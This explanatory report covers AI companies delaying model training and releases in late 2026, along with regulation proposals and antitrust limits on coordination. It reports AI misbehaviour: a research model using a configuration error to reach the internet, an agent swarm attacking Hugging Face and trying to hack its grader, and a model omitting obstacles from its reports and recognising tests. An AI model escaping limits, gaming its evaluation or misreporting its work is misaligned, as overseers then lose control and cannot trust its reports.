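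These percentages depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities either. Controlled access was best in only 8% of cases with a narrower range and in 32% with a wider one. In the baseline, open weights with safeguards have about four times the everyday benefits of controlled access, which helps explain why they do so well. No policy was best in every case, so the model is more useful for identifying what a company should find out before it restricts access than for choosing a policy.

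A company's interests can lead it to release a model earlier or later than is best for society. In the opening example, the company released too early because outsiders bore most of the harm. Commey points out that a company may also restrict a model for too long, since controlled access brings in subscriptions and keeps customers dependent on the company even if the restriction protects no one.

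## What happened when companies delayed models in late 2026?

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced delays to work on their strongest models. Some delays affected release, and others affected training or internal use. A company earns nothing from a finished model while its release is delayed. Delaying training loses no sales at first, because the model does not exist yet, but it may leave the company with a weaker product than its rivals some months later.

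| Company | What it delayed | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | From September, ending by 23 October | A research model had got onto the internet |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | Concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic | General release of some new models | Disclosed 30 November | Its filters against misuse were not good enough |
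| Anthropic | Full internal use of one model | Disclosed 30 November | It wanted more testing and stronger monitoring |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January at the earliest | It wanted better security and alignment first |
| Anthropic | Use of new models to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To limit how fast AI can improve itself |

### OpenAI's training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

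OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 23 October, the company said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access. Reuters adds that OpenAI disclosed a flaw in widely used software at the same time.

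The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was separate. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence because an agent that keeps trying finishes more jobs, but it may also look for ways around restrictions meant to stop it.

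OpenAI confirmed the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing was convenient if OpenAI wanted to look careful, but the Wall Street Journal had already reported the delay, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 over this kind of problem. But in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). This makes its good results harder to trust. OpenAI compared the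 new models with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks.

Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped Artificial Analysis' index later that month. Both companies must have done most of the work before 28 September, so they would probably have released these models whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI did not fall far behind, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked it second after the new release.

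No public figure separates the delay's effect on OpenAI's business from other factors. Anthropic won back much of its share of use on OpenRouter during the autumn, but it had also cut its prices. OpenAI also still had a recent model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. A company that delays an update a few weeks after a major release has less to lose than one whose best model is already old.

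### Anthropic's later start to training

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

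*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company has also repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built computing clusters with tightly limited access to make its models harder to steal. Many of these employees come from the teams that build its models, so the company loses some research as well as time.

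Some coverage, including Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described this as a delayed release, although the model did not exist yet. The confusion is understandable, because Amodei disclosed delays to finished models in the same essay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". The company had postponed some launches until it could improve its misuse filters, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. In that passage, Amodei did not name the models or say how much the delays cost.

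If a new model raises sales by 20%, as assumed earlier, delaying its release by six weeks would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $1.6 billion. Delaying pretraining by six weeks would cost as much only if the finished model also reached customers six weeks late. That loss would come in 2027, and it would be smaller if the researchers used the time to find better training methods.

### The 14-day wait

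Anthropic also said that after training any model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the wait a small first step towards a speed limit. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

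Because the rule restricts research rather than sales, it mainly hurts Anthropic by slowing progress on the next model, and it need not delay revenue from the current one. The rule is a voluntary experiment, and its effects depend largely on which models Anthropic decides have advanced the frontier.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used to calibrate the racing model, estimated how much these measures would slow AI development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the estimates as medians of wide ranges.

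| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous abilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

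The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies each time a company trains a better model. The estimates for waiting periods assume that they remain in force while AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has promised only a trial.

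These figures measure only how much later dangerous abilities would arrive. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal and better behaved. If that work succeeds, the delay could reduce risk more than two or three extra days would on their own. Outsiders cannot judge that until the model exists.

### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei published the essay, so investors did not, at least, treat the delay as a disaster.

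It is much harder to show that investors welcomed the delay. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts thought the rumours were overblown, but investors could have read them as a sign of strong technology. Anthropic then published a paper on the subject and said it had no real-world consequences. Investors may also have liked other parts of the essay, or concluded that a model needing this much preparation would be very good.

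The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). A 7% rise at that value is about $120 billion, many times any reasonable estimate of what six weeks would cost or save.

The shares were also very volatile. They had fallen below their offer price of $83 within a week of the listing, Terrats reports in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above it, at around $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). A 7% gain at one opening is small compared with that swing. Analysts also had less than two weeks of trading from which to judge a normal daily move.

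Anthropic's revenue will not show soon whether the delay hurt its business. The quarter in which it announced the delay has not ended, and customers can still buy Fable 5.2, which had been on sale for only three weeks at the time of the announcement. If the later start lets a rival overtake Anthropic, that will probably become visible only when the delayed model would otherwise have come out.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

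Amodei had first called for slower development on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing development now. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, going after targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that was grading them.

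The attack did little damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do far more. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He says every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because others had experienced milder versions.

Amodei did not support earlier calls for a pause, such as an open letter in 2023. The models of that time could not act on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Today's models can do both. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

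This argument depends on what companies do with the time and on who slows down. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is true only if their competitors slow down too. The essay therefore divides the work into what one company can do, what companies in democratic countries must do together, and what governments must negotiate with countries such as China.

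In September, Anthropic committed to only one of these measures, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In November, Amodei added more measures and outlined a law.

| Subject | What Anthropic says it does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Gives METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's | The same at every frontier company |
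| Risk assessment | Assesses the risks of internal training | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and release | Has held back models until its filters improve | Tests by the government or licensed organisations, and government power to block a release |
| AI that improves AI | Waits 14 days, as an experiment | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially |
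| Pace of the industry | Has delayed its own next pretraining run | Limits that apply to every frontier company |

Amodei describes two ways a law could slow the whole industry. It could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training or use of models above certain levels of ability until their safety and security have improved to match. He is open to both but prefers the second, because it would give companies that want to move faster a reason to make their technology safer. He suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted.

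Lifland prefers a cap on computing. The science of assessing AI risk is still poor, so companies could dispute officials' judgements about whether a model is safe enough. A computing cap would not require such a judgement about each model, but it would slow careful and careless companies alike, so it would not reward safety in the way Amodei wants.

Amodei also opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. A leading company that followed every rule could still be liable for negligence. That makes the proposal less favourable to Anthropic than it might have been, since companies often ask for legal protection in return for accepting regulation.

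### What other companies and critics said

*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours. They gave up little by agreeing, because Amodei had not asked them to stop anything by a particular date.

OpenAI has gone furthest of these companies. It delayed both training and a release in September, and published proposals on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They also defend competition, which they say drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before AI passes each new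 threshold of ability.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want safeguards in place before AI advances further, but they would limit different things. Anthropic's Amodei focuses on how fast AI improves. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman also want an adjustable limit on how far AI gets ahead of people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits.

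In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education-technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) doubts that a movable ceiling would restrain anyone and calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A score of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is precise, but it may not reveal the added danger that can come from later training on hacking or other tasks.

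Google, Meta and xAI have been less specific. Hassabis and Musk supported the idea of pacing, but Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon in the following two months. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. He was speaking in favour of audits and controls, which a company can accept without slowing down. All three companies joined the White House accord described below, but it does not commit them to any delay.

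Critics of Anthropic disagree about what is wrong with its plan. Lifland thinks the plan is much too weak. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause research on AI development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. It believes making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone could not last long enough. Amodei also wants international coordination, but he thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

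More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, Nolan reports. They called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over its safety practices, spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. For these critics, a 14-day wait before a model helps build its successor still allows the practice they want to stop.

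Others regard the call to slow down as self-serving. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader benefits if everyone slows down equally, because its rivals then have less chance to catch up. Trent similarly compares the proposal to a moat. Karpf adds on his blog that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

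Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is more practical. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection by calling for the government to have the power to block training and releases. Until a law grants that power, an evaluator can report that Anthropic has broken a promise but can't force the company to keep it.

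The accusation of self-interest is also weaker against the November delay than against the September essay. Anthropic delayed its own training without waiting for anyone else, and gave competitors at least six weeks to gain on it. But it did so 11 days after its shares began trading, and a short delay that wins over employees, officials and cautious customers could be good business. The decision is consistent with both sincere concern and commercial calculation. A longer delay that clearly lost Anthropic its lead would be better evidence of sincere concern.

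### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed its delay, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with five frontier model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

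The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, including their own monitoring, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. In principle, an external auditor could discover that a company had skipped a safety test, and its board could then delay a release. Amodei says the accord also advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. It also has no penalties and no provisions on how fast companies may develop AI, so Gan concludes that it would not slow a race. An auditor can check whether a company has kept its promises, but no signatory has promised to delay a model.

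The six signatories also do not include Amazon, which makes its own models, or any Chinese developer. A signatory that delayed a model after a bad audit could therefore lose customers to a company outside the accord, or to another signatory with a more lenient board.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine. Audits backed by law would be harder to ignore, but they still wouldn't delay a release unless the law also specified what should happen after a company failed one.

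### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

If every leading company would prefer a slower race, they could in theory agree on one, but competition law makes this risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can still decide alone to hold back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1.

Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal, regardless of its benefits. An agreement among several developers not to release better models before a certain date would restrict what customers could buy, so a court might treat it the same way. Individuals can go to prison for the most serious violations, and customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

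A court might instead weigh the effects of the agreement, particularly if it were part of a wider effort to set technical standards. Even then, safety would be a difficult defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that a company cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to wait because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar claim.

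Authorities have taken action against carmakers over agreements to hold back technology. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American manufacturers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled the case. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreement between AI companies to delay models would also hold back technology, although the companies would say that it made products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreements made cars dirtier.

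Some cooperation is much less risky. Companies can usually share warnings about security flaws, and American authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break competition law. Companies can also develop safety standards together if each remains free to decide when to release its products. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk for some joint research and standard-setting, but it generally does not cover agreements about how members market their products.

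The legal risk of public statements falls in between. Two companies do not break the Sherman Act just by slowing down at the same time. But the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies for inviting a rival to collude. In 2006, it acted against the advertising company Valassis over remarks to investors about its pricing. A chief executive who publicly told rivals that his company would wait if they did could face a similar accusation. Asking Congress for a law is much safer, because American courts generally protect lobbying even when the proposed law would restrict competition. If Congress imposed a 60-day wait, the companies would have to obey it and would not need an agreement with each other.

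In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. AI companies have also called for an exemption from competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that safety talks can be organised without an exemption. Under a broad exemption, companies could also use meetings about release timing to protect their prices or keep out newcomers.

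The Defense Production Act offers a narrower route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against competition claims. Officials have to supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. No one has tested whether it could cover an agreement to delay AI models.

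Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. There is no known letter or other public assurance covering a joint delay by AI developers. A letter would not stop customers or state governments from suing.

Informal encouragement from the White House would not be enough either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus petrol to support prices. They argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions because the officials had not approved the scheme in the way Congress required.
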